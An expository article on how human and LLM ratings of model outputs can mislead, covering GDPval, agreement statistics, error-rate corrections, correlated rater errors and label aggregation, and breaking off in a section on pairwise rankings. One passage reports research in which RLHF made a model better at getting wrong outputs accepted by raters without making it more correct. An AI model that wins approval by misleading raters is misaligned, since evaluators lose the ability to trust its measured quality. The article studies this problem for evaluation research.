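# Human judgement in AI evaluation: how ratings of outputs can mislead about model properties

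## From ratings of outputs to claims about a model

In human evaluation of an AI model, people inspect the model's outputs and judge how good they are. Developers and researchers rely on it where a computer cannot check the output automatically. A program can verify a sum or run code against tests, but people have to judge whether a legal memo is sound, a medical answer is safe or a story is original. From many such judgements, researchers make claims about the model itself, such as that it is more truthful than its predecessor or as good as a professional.

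A rater is a person who judges a model's output, and a rating is one rater's judgement of one output or one pair of outputs. When several people rate the same item, an aggregation rule, such as a majority vote or an average, combines their ratings into a single value called the label. Researchers sometimes treat a label as correct and score models or other raters against it. Such a label is a reference label, which many papers call a gold label.

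Drawing a conclusion about a model from ratings of its outputs takes several steps of inference. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, liken the problem to measuring ideology or democracy. Evaluators start from a broad idea, narrow it to an explicit definition, build an instrument (raters, guidelines, scoring rules) and apply it to get numbers. In the paper's running example, text that demeans social groups, evaluators have to decide which groups count, which phrases are demeaning, and whether linguists, members of those groups or cheaper crowdworkers should do the rating. Any of these choices can change the final number, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which ones the evaluators made.

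### One evaluation from end to end

OpenAI built GDPval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), to measure how well models do paid office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) documents each step in enough detail to follow.

**Prompts.** Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced. The average task takes an expert seven hours. Human graders judged outputs for a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. The assumption is that these tasks represent the occupation, though the paper acknowledges that they leave out manual work, proprietary software, conversations with colleagues, and the effort of finding out what the client wants.

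The researchers sampled three outputs per prompt from each of seven models. They assume that these outputs resemble what a user would get, but outputs depend on the prompt as well as the model. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and its page layouts raised its win rate by five percentage points.

**Ratings.** Professionals in the relevant occupation compared the model's deliverable with the human one, with neither labelled. Each comparison took over an hour on average. This step assumes that graders can find the faults in that time and that they judge the work, not its author. The second assumption is a little shaky because, as Patwardhan and colleagues concede, graders may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

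Three graders judged each sample, giving nine comparisons per prompt and model, or 1,980 per model over the whole subset. That is generous compared with the usual practice that Korn and Welty (2026) describe in *Building better AI benchmarks*, where most researchers use one to five raters per item and often keep only the most common verdict. A comment that three of five raters call toxic then gets the same label as one that all five call toxic. Anyone who does this assumes that there is one right answer and that disagreement is noise.

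Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% of its deliverables rated better than the human's or as good. The paper's next sentence states that models match or beat experts "in just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with 47.6% unless it counts something else. Counting ties as successes is an aggregation rule, and under it a model that scores 50% loses more comparisons than it wins if there are any ties.

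The paper concludes that the best models "are approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". "Quality" here means whatever mix of strengths the graders had in mind. Claude Opus 4.1, the winner, did especially well on aesthetics, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A reader who needs correct calculations might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

GDPval scores have since risen considerably. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Interpreting a higher score still requires all the assumptions above, and anyone comparing it with the 2025 figure also needs to know who or what did the grading.

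### What a rater has to do in each format

Most human evaluations use a single score, a pairwise preference or a checklist.

A rater who gives a single score, usually on a scale such as 1 to 5, has to keep a standard in mind and decide how much each fault should lower the score. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examined what affects such scores. One group of crowdworkers scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether the same outputs contained each of ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting what the request contained lowered it much less. So a model could make more factual errors than another and still score higher if it refused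 less often.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater only has to say which of two outputs is better. This is easier than scoring each output because it requires no absolute standard, but the result does not show whether either output is good or why the rater preferred one of them.

With a checklist or rubric, somebody else decides in advance what matters, and the rater goes through the criteria one at a time, marking each as met or not met or awarding points. The rater needs patience and must avoid the halo effect, in which an overall impression of the output influences the verdicts on separate criteria. The advantage is that anyone can later see which criteria a model failed.

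*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared pairwise preferences with rubric scoring, using 51 practising lawyers as raters. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, which were set by varying the instructions on qualities such as depth and precision. Each lawyer alternated between the two formats from task to task. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores 54.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Pairwise judgements were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes each against 4.7 for rubric scoring. Within the rubrics, about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

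The better answers were usually longer, so this result is a less clear win for pairwise preference than it looks. In 300 follow-up comparisons, the researchers reversed which answer was longer, and they estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better answer was associated with length. That estimate assumes that extra length helps a good answer as much as brevity hurts it. It also doesn't prove bias, because thorough legal work may need more words. The study shows that raters recovered an order the researchers had built in, but that falls short of showing that they recognise good legal work.

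### Why some claims are hard to test

There may be no correct answer to check a rating against. If two wedding guests disagree about which speech was better, no fact would settle it. The same problem arises in professional work. Yang and colleagues point out that court results are a poor measure of legal briefs, since the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of the brief's quality. Asking more raters gives a better estimate of what raters think, but whether that measures quality depends on how the evaluator defined quality.

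**Checking may take more time, evidence or skill than the rater has.** When a mechanic tells a driver that the gearbox needs replacing, a second mechanic with the car on a lift could check, but the driver can't. The driver's rating of the advice would mostly reflect how convincing it sounded. Hosking and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem among their crowdworkers, whose agreement was 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error (1 would be perfect agreement). Raters can recognise a refusal just by reading the response, but to check a fact they have to look it up.

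**The property may not be in the text at all.** *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a football referee who relies on a linesman to report whether a player is offside. A linesman who does his best and gets it wrong has said something untrue without being dishonest. If he had taken a bribe, the raised flag would look exactly the same. A video replay shows whether the flag was right, but not whether the linesman believed it was.

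For language models, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty, which is whether a model's statements match its beliefs, from accuracy, which is whether its beliefs match the truth. A rater who checks an answer against an encyclopedia is comparing the statement with the truth, and so measures neither. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true. MASK addresses this by treating a belief as something that shows up consistently across a model's responses, so it needs more than the one output a rater sees. Intent and understanding are also hard to judge from a single output. For example, a proof that a model recalled from its training data reads just like one it worked out.

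### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely ratings agree when the same raters, or others, judge the same thing again. Validity is how well the ratings measure the property that the claim is about. Papers report reliability far more readily than validity because it requires only a second set of ratings.

The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree. It can flatter them, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa, the best-known correction, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

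kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 outputs, each passes 90, and they agree on 90:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater A fails** | 5 | 5 |

If the two raters judged independently, both would pass an output with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. In the table, at least one rater failed 15 of the outputs, but both failed only five of those, so the raters are not doing well at finding bad outputs despite their 90% agreement overall.

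Kappa depends heavily on how common each verdict is. If both raters had passed half the outputs and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues used for the figures of 0.64 and 0.94, is 0.88 for the table above, twice the value of kappa for the same ratings. Readers therefore need to know which coefficient a paper uses to interpret its agreement figure.

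Real evaluations can look much like the worked case. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since most cases had two physicians, pairs agreed about 77.5% of the time, against roughly 65% expected by chance. That puts kappa near 0.37 (a rough calculation from the published totals, not a figure the paper reports). The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, so a few harsh graders do not explain the disagreement. In GDPval, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, on a scale where random grading would give 50%.

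Agreement statistics can reveal low reliability, but not a mistake that all the raters share. Suppose five raters all believe that antibiotics cure the common cold. They judge 20 answers, ten of which recommend antibiotics for a cold and ten of which correctly advise against them. All five pass the first ten and fail the others. Agreement is 100% and kappa is 1 for every pair of raters, but every label is wrong. These raters would give a score of 100% to a model that repeats the myth and zero to a model that answers correctly. Adding 50 more raters with the same belief would not correct the labels, and neither would any aggregation rule that follows a unanimous verdict.

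Agreement therefore does not establish validity, and without an answer key, validity needs other evidence. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows methods from economists who survey people about what they would pay for something. One method checks whether different measures of the same thing agree, and another compares what a model says with what it does. The paper relies most on theoretical validity, which requires only a prediction about what should change a response. For human ratings, one such prediction is that a rating of factual accuracy should fall if someone adds an error to the output but stay the same if someone changes the font.

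Hosking and colleagues ran a check of this kind by showing raters some responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Such responses deserve a low mark for relevance, but the change of prompt doesn't affect whether their facts are true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms. The raters still marked them down for factual errors, so their "factuality" ratings partly measured something other than factual accuracy.

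### Ratings in training and automatic judging

Human ratings also shape models before anyone evaluates them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters typically compare pairs of outputs, and developers turn their preferences into a reward signal that trains the model to produce outputs people rate highly.

People cannot rate every output that a training run generates, so developers usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which outputs raters would prefer. The reward model then scores outputs during training. If raters systematically prefer longer or more confident answers, the reward model can learn that preference too.

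An LLM judge is a language model that rates outputs in place of people, usually in evaluation. According to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), most work has had the judge pick the better of two outputs or give one output a numerical score, though yes-or-no verdicts on separate criteria are becoming more common. Researchers often check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. A judge that had learned the antibiotics myth from the five raters above would get a perfect score on that test.

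## Statistical theory: how rating errors distort scores and comparisons

Five raters who all believe the same myth are an extreme case. Most raters catch some bad outputs and miss others, and simple algebra shows how those mistakes change a model's score.

### The approval rate

Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and a rater either accepts or rejects it. Three numbers then determine how often raters approve of a model:

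- p, the share of the model's outputs that are right
- t, the probability that a rater accepts a right output
- f, the false acceptance rate, which is the probability that a rater accepts a wrong output

Right outputs make up a share p of the total, and raters accept a fraction t of them. Wrong outputs make up the remaining 1 − p, and raters accept a fraction f of those. Adding the two gives:

approval = p·t + (1 − p)·f

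Epidemiologists have long used the same relation. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that when a test makes mistakes, the share of positive results is a bad estimate of the share of people who have the disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the relation to LLM judges, and the same algebra holds for human judges.

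The approval rate can overstate or understate how often a model is right. In an example from Lee and colleagues, raters approve 90% of right outputs (t = 0.9) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), so approval overstates the quality of any model that is right less than 75% of the time and understates the quality of any better one. This happens because a better model gives raters fewer wrong outputs to accept and more right ones to reject.

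The formula also covers pairwise comparisons, where p is the share of pairs in which model A's output really is better, t is the chance that raters pick A in those pairs, and f is the chance that they pick A in the other pairs.

Rearranging the formula gives approval = f + p·(t − f). If two models have the same t and f, subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves:

approval of A − approval of B = (p of A − p of B)·(t − f)

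Rating errors multiply the gap between the models by t − f, so the better model still comes out ahead on average as long as raters accept right outputs more often than wrong ones. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, a true gap of 5 percentage points appears as 3.5. This error is fairly harmless, and evaluators can make up for the smaller gap by collecting about twice as many ratings.

### How the worse model can win

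The trouble starts when raters find one model's mistakes harder to spot than the other's. Suppose model B writes more persuasively than model A, so that raters accept half of its wrong outputs but only a fifth of A's:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right (p) | 60% | 55% |
| Acceptance rate for right outputs (t) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| False acceptance rate (f) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Right and accepted | 54% | 49.5% |
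| Wrong and accepted | 8% | 22.5% |
| **Approval** | **62%** | **72%** |

B is the worse model but scores ten points higher than A. A smaller gap between the false acceptance rates would still reverse the ranking, since B overtakes A once B's rate passes about 0.28.

Collecting more data can make the problem worse. With one rating on each of 100 outputs per model, the margin of error on B's ten-point lead is about 13 points, so a careful evaluator would call the result inconclusive. With 10,000 outputs per model, the margin is 1.3 points, and the same evaluator would confidently but wrongly conclude that B is better.

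Adding more raters does not help either. Averaging their verdicts leaves the expected approval rates at 62% for A and 72% for B. If five raters vote on each output and make their mistakes independently, the majority accepts about 62% of A's outputs and 77% of B's. Voting removes most of the false acceptances for A because each rater usually rejects A's wrong outputs. But each rater has a 50% chance of accepting any wrong output from B, so the majority also has a 50% chance of accepting it.

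False acceptance rates differ between real models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured a rate of 41.0% for one version of a model and 65.1% for another. Approval rose from the first version to the second, but correctness barely changed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) documents a case in which ratings reversed the order of two models, though the judges were LLMs instead of people. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions that had an answer key. A judge then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the right choice. Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, but the judge Mistral Large approved 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. A second judge also ranked Qwen higher.

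Most of the difference here was in t, the share of right answers that the judge accepted. Mistral Large accepted about 75% of Gemma's right answers and 99% of Qwen's. Some of its rejections may have been fair, because a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning. But anyone who compared the models' accuracy by their approval rates would have picked the less accurate one.

### Correcting for rating errors

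If t and f are known, solving the approval formula for p recovers the true quality. This is the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (approval − f) / (t − f)

For model A this gives (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.60, and for model B (0.72 − 0.5) / 0.4 = 0.55. Both match the true values, and A again scores higher than B.

Now suppose an evaluator measures the error rates on A's outputs and uses them for both models to save money. B's corrected score becomes (0.72 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 0.74. B's lead has grown from ten points to 14, so the "corrected" comparison is further from the truth than the raw one. Fiedler derives the size of this mistake. In the notation used here, the error in B's score is:

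[p·(t of B − t of A) + (1 − p)·(f of B − f of A)] / (t of A − f of A)

where p is B's true quality. With the figures above it comes to 0.45 × 0.3 / 0.7, or 19 points. The division matters because a rater who can barely tell right from wrong has a small t − f, which magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. In the biology case, using Qwen's error rates for both models turned a raw deficit of 12.7 points for Gemma into one of 33.0, when Gemma was really 4.8 points ahead.

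Evaluators therefore must measure t and f separately for each model, on outputs whose correctness they know. Even that may not be enough if the raters are poor. When Fiedler gave each model its own error rates, the 95% interval for the biology gap ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, because t − f for Gemma was only about 0.09.

The correction can also give a wider margin of error than checking the same number of outputs and counting the right ones. Suppose an evaluator uses 100 right and 100 wrong outputs from each of A and B to estimate t and f, then collects unlimited ratings on new outputs. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the margin of error is about 7 points for A and 14 for B, far too wide to detect a true gap of 5. If the evaluator instead checked 200 random outputs from each model and counted the right ones, the margin would be about 7 points for both. Lee and colleagues compared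 the two approaches for seven LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the correction to beat a direct count of the human labels, though one was on an easier benchmark.

The correction has an advantage over counting because the known outputs need not contain the same share of right answers as the test set. An evaluator can reuse them in later tests of the same model, as long as t and f stay the same.

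Correcting for rating errors also matters a lot when the property is rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an LLM judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. The judge recognised 87.1% of true matches and wrongly accepted 3.2% of non-matches. The paper's main conclusions were the same with or without the correction. But while the formula leaves a raw rate of 20% at 20%, it lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2%, so more than half of the apparent matches in the second case would be false. An evaluator counting rare harmful outputs would face the same problem even with raters this accurate.

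Raters' error rates are hard to measure on hard-to-test claims because no one knows the correct answers. Evaluators can plant errors in outputs or use easier questions with known answers, but the resulting error rates may differ from those on the hard claims. The Dawid-Skene method estimates error rates without known answers, though it needs assumptions about how raters' mistakes are related.

### Sources of variation in ratings

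So far a rater has been a pair of probabilities. On a scale such as 1 to 5, it is more useful to ask why two ratings differ. Generalizability theory, a branch of educational and psychological measurement, splits the variance of ratings into parts with different causes. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) used it on a survey of science and mathematics teachers, with survey items and raters as separate sources of error. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applied it to human and AI scores for essays. For ratings of model outputs, four parts are enough:

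| Part | What it means | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Some outputs get higher ratings than others from everyone | Nothing, since this is what the ratings are supposed to detect |
| Rater | Some raters are harsher than others on everything | More raters |
| Rater-by-item | A rater likes a particular output more than other raters do | More raters |
| Occasion | The same rater would rate the same output differently on another day | More raters, or repeat ratings |

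If K raters each rate an output m times, the reliability of their average for ranking outputs is:

reliability = item / (item + rater-by-item/K + occasion/(K·m))

Here each word stands for the variance of that part. The rater part is missing because a harsh rater who judges every output lowers all their scores equally. It appears as an extra term, rater/K, if the absolute score matters or different raters judge different outputs. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) gives the general version of both formulas.

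Suppose the item part is 0.4, the rater part 0.1, the rater-by-item part 0.3 and the occasion part 0.2. One rating then has a reliability of 0.44 for ranking outputs. Ten ratings from the same person raise it to 0.56, while one rating from each of ten people raises it to 0.89. Repeated ratings from one person average out their lapses of attention but not their tastes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) makes the equivalent point about LLM judges, that averaging several runs reduces the random fluctuation in a judge's scores but not its systematic errors.

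An evaluator who collects only one rating from each rater for each output cannot separate the last two parts. A disagreement between two raters could then reflect either a lasting difference of opinion or momentary carelessness, which require different remedies.

When evaluators compare models instead of individual outputs, differences between items also become a source of error, because another set of prompts would have given a different average. Adding prompts reduces this error but not the error from raters. Given the variances above, if three raters each judge a model's outputs on the same 1,000 prompts, raters add about 80 times as much error to the model's average as items do. If three other raters judge the second model, adding prompts will not remove the difference in harshness between the two groups. Having the same raters judge both models will remove it, unless some of them are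 harsher on one model in particular.

If all the raters share a mistake, the calculation counts its effect as item variance, and reliability goes up.

### Why ten raters may be worth three

Averaging several ratings helps because raters' mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel less when the same output fools everybody. Suppose K raters judge an output, each vote has variance v, and the errors of any two raters have correlation r. The variance of their average combines K variances and K(K − 1) covariances of size r·v:

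variance of the average = [K·v + K(K − 1)·r·v] / K² = v·[1 + (K − 1)·r] / K

Independent votes would have given v/K. So K correlated votes are only as precise as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)·r)

Ten raters whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.3 provide only as much information as 10 / 3.7, or about 2.7, independent raters. A hundred such raters are equivalent to about 3.3, and adding more can never raise the equivalent number above 1/r. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives this result for repeated answers from a language model. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources of information are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that correlated errors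 can badly affect LLM judges.

Raters who work alone can still make correlated errors, because some mistakes are harder to spot than others. Suppose half of a model's wrong outputs contain an obvious mistake, which each rater misses 20% of the time, and half contain a subtle one, which each rater misses 80% of the time. Across all the wrong outputs, the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.36, so ten raters are equivalent to about 2.4 raters with uncorrelated errors. A large panel voting by majority would reject nearly all the outputs with obvious mistakes and accept nearly all those with subtle ones, so its false acceptance rate would be about 50%, the same as a single rater's.

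To estimate r, evaluators have to separate raters' mistakes from their agreement on correct ratings. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) recommends calculating the correlation separately for items that are right and items that are wrong. Pooling all the items would treat ten raters who never make a mistake as one rater, because they always agree.

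Correlated errors may not matter in every setting. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) tested whether votes on the same prompt in Chatbot Arena were correlated enough to widen the margins of error and found almost no effect. However, Arena users write their own prompts, so few prompts are likely to have many votes. The test also would not detect a bias shared across all prompts, such as a preference for longer answers.

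### Noise limits measured agreement

Researchers often check an automatic score by correlating it with human ratings. If the ratings are noisy, the correlation comes out too low even for an excellent score. Random noise in the ratings does not change how they vary together with the automatic score, but it does increase their spread, and a correlation divides by that spread. The result is:

observed correlation = correlation with noise-free ratings × √reliability

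Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the highest correlation anyone can expect to observe with noisy ratings is the square root of the ratings' reliability. Statisticians call this the noise ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's estimates of how safe streets look with people's ratings of street images. The correlation was 0.262 and the ceiling was 0.737, so the estimated correlation with noise-free ratings is 0.262 divided by 0.737, or 0.355. Noise therefore explains some of the weak result, but most of the shortfall comes from the model. In the same data, the ceiling would be 0.366 with one rating per image and 0.780 with ten.

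The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the number of raters. If single raters have an average reliability of ρ, the mean of K raters has:

reliability = K·ρ / (1 + (K − 1)·ρ)

This assumes that the raters are interchangeable, as *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) notes. In *PainterBench*, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026) collected 12 creativity ratings for each of 2,700 drawings by AI models and 300 by people. Agreement among single raters was 0.25, and the reliability of the 12-rater average was 0.80. The formula predicts 0.80 from 0.25, but this is only a rough check because the paper uses different coefficients for the two figures. *PainterBench* states that the remaining noise weakens correlations and widens intervals but does not bias the models' average scores. This is true of random noise, but a bias that most raters share would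 still distort the averages.

Percentage agreement has a ceiling too. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested an automatic scorer, JEV, on pairs of statements from which people had chosen one. Two people judging the same pair made the same choice 75.2% of the time. A scorer reaches the highest possible agreement by always picking the majority's choice, but it still disagrees with the minority. If every pair split people in the same proportion, 75.2% agreement would mean a split of about 85.5 to 14.5, and the ceiling would be 85.5%. The ceiling calculated from the actual votes was 87.1%, and JEV reached 80.1%.

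JEV thus agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. This doesn't make it a better judge than a person, because a scorer that follows the majority will agree with a randomly chosen rater more often than a second randomly chosen rater does. For correlations, *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports separate ceilings for a typical individual rater and for an ideal predictor of the average rating.

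This algebra doesn't give the values of t, f or r for a particular group of raters. In the example of models A and B, A would have stayed ahead if the false acceptance rate for B had been 0.25, but B would have been ahead at 0.30. Theory gives no reason to expect one rate over the other. The rate depends on who the raters are, how long they have and whose outputs they are reading, so evaluators have to measure it.

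## Statistical theory: ways of combining ratings

Suppose five raters judge four outputs from model A and four from model B, and either approve or reject each one. The table gives the number of approvals for each output and the models' scores under three aggregation rules:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Majority vote | Mean | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
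| **Model B** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

B wins by majority vote, while A wins by the mean and by unanimity. All the scores come from the same 40 ratings and none of them is a mistake, because the rules answer different questions:

- **Majority vote:** what share of the outputs do most raters approve?
- **Mean:** how likely is a randomly chosen rater to approve a randomly chosen output?
- **Unanimity:** what share of the outputs does nobody object to?

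A developer who wants to know how often users will be happy with an answer should look at the mean rating. Someone choosing leaflets for a hospital, where one doctor's objection could be serious, may prefer to require unanimity. Majority vote suits outputs that are either right or wrong, because the votes are then evidence of whether the output is right.

Majority vote also discards the size of each majority. If one fewer rater had approved each of B's first three outputs, B's majority score would have fallen from 75% to zero, but its mean only from 50% to 35%.

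### Majority vote and shared errors

The mathematical case for majority vote goes back to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem assumes voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches 100%. If each rater is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is right 78% of the time, and that of five raters is right 84% of the time.

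A majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when raters are worse than a coin flip. This can happen on wrong outputs even if raters do well on average. If each rater has a 60% chance of accepting a wrong output, a majority of five independent raters will accept it 68% of the time. So majority voting needs raters who accept more than half of the right outputs and fewer than half of the wrong ones.

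Ratings are often not independent, even when raters never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence or heat and noise in the room.

Shared errors can make a larger panel less accurate. Suppose each rater is right 90% of the time on four-fifths of outputs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which repeat a popular misconception. A majority of five is right 82.6% of the time, but accuracy falls towards 80% as the panel grows further. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances leave each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

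Majority vote also gives every rater the same weight, which can waste expertise. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time joins two novices who are each right 60% of the time. A majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the evaluator would do better to ask the expert alone.

### Dawid and Skene: estimating each rater's errors

An obvious remedy is to give better raters more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to identify them without knowing the correct answers, by estimating the answers and the raters' error rates together. They were considering medical records, where several doctors may take a patient's history and nobody knows the true response.

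The method assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. It also assumes that each rater has a fixed confusion table, which gives the probability of each possible rating for each true label. With two labels, the table contains just t and f, the rater's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
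2. Treat the guesses as correct, and count how often each rater accepts right outputs and wrong ones. This gives the confusion tables and the share of outputs that are right.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each output is right, given who passed it and who failed it.
4. Repeat step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and continue until the numbers settle.

Here is one round by hand. Three raters pass (P) or fail (F) 16 outputs:

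| Ratings from raters 1, 2 and 3 | Number of outputs | Majority label | Probability of being right after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, P, P | 7 | Right | 97% |
| P, P, F | 1 | Right | 47% |
| P, F, F | 4 | Wrong | 6% |
| F, P, F | 3 | Wrong | 9% |
| F, F, F | 1 | Wrong | 1% |

Majority vote labels eight outputs right and eight wrong. Rater 1 passed all eight of the "right" outputs and four of the "wrong" ones. Because the sample is small, the calculation adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary fail to each group so that no rater gets an error rate of exactly zero. Rater 1's acceptance rates are then 9/10 for "right" outputs and 5/10 for "wrong" ones. The same method gives 9/10 and 4/10 for rater 2, and 8/10 and 1/10 for rater 3.

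Raters 1 and 2 passed one output that rater 3 failed. If it is right, the probability of those three ratings is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. If it is wrong, the probability is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.180. The first guess was that right and wrong outputs are equally common, so the probability that this one is right is 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.180), or 47%. This is below half, even though two of the three raters passed the output, because both of them often pass outputs that the other raters fail. A second round lowers the figure to 42%.

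In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) work through a similar case, in which the label chosen by two of three raters has only an 11% probability of being correct. They also note that a rater who passes 90% of outputs, whether good or bad, has no effect on the result.

Giving each rater a single reliability weight is simpler but may not help much. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested this with simulated raters. It barely improved on majority vote, while Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels markedly better. One likely reason is that a single weight cannot represent leniency. In the example above, a pass from rater 1 multiplies the odds that an output is right by only 1.8, but a fail cuts them to a fifth.

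### What Dawid-Skene cannot detect

The ratings alone do not determine which label means "right". If someone swapped "right" and "wrong" in the estimated true labels and reversed every rater's confusion table to match, the method would fit the ratings equally well. The starting guess usually determines which of the two solutions the method returns. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts from tables in which each rater nearly always gives the true label, and describes this as encoding a belief that most raters are consistent.

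If that belief is false, the method treats the majority's error as the truth. If a pharmacist who judges all 20 answers correctly joined the five raters who think that antibiotics cure colds, Dawid-Skene would estimate that the five are nearly perfect and that the pharmacist is nearly always wrong. A rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, so the method would then count the pharmacist's correct verdicts as further evidence for the myth.

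Smaller like-minded groups can also distort the result, because Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed and so treats agreement within a group as independent evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with LLM judges in which a method that has the correct error rates for every judge still picks the wrong label, only because it assumes independence. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reduces the weight of AI agents that share a base model, so that the whole group counts as roughly one vote. An evaluator has no such record of what human raters have in common and would have to guess at the groups.

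Another simplifying assumption is that a rater is equally likely to miss a glaring mistake and a subtle one. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses this by adding terms for each item, including one for its difficulty.

Some correct answers from outside the rater pool would help in estimating the raters' error rates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used 400 human labels to set the starting values when combining two LLM classifiers. The starting values matter a great deal with only two raters, because many different sets of error rates fit the same ratings. However, later rounds of estimation can still drift away from a good starting point. Keeping the known labels fixed in every round would be a stronger safeguard.

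### Pairwise preferences and ties

With pairwise preferences, the evaluator has to turn many separate contests into one ranking, often when some models have never met. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength and assumes:

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

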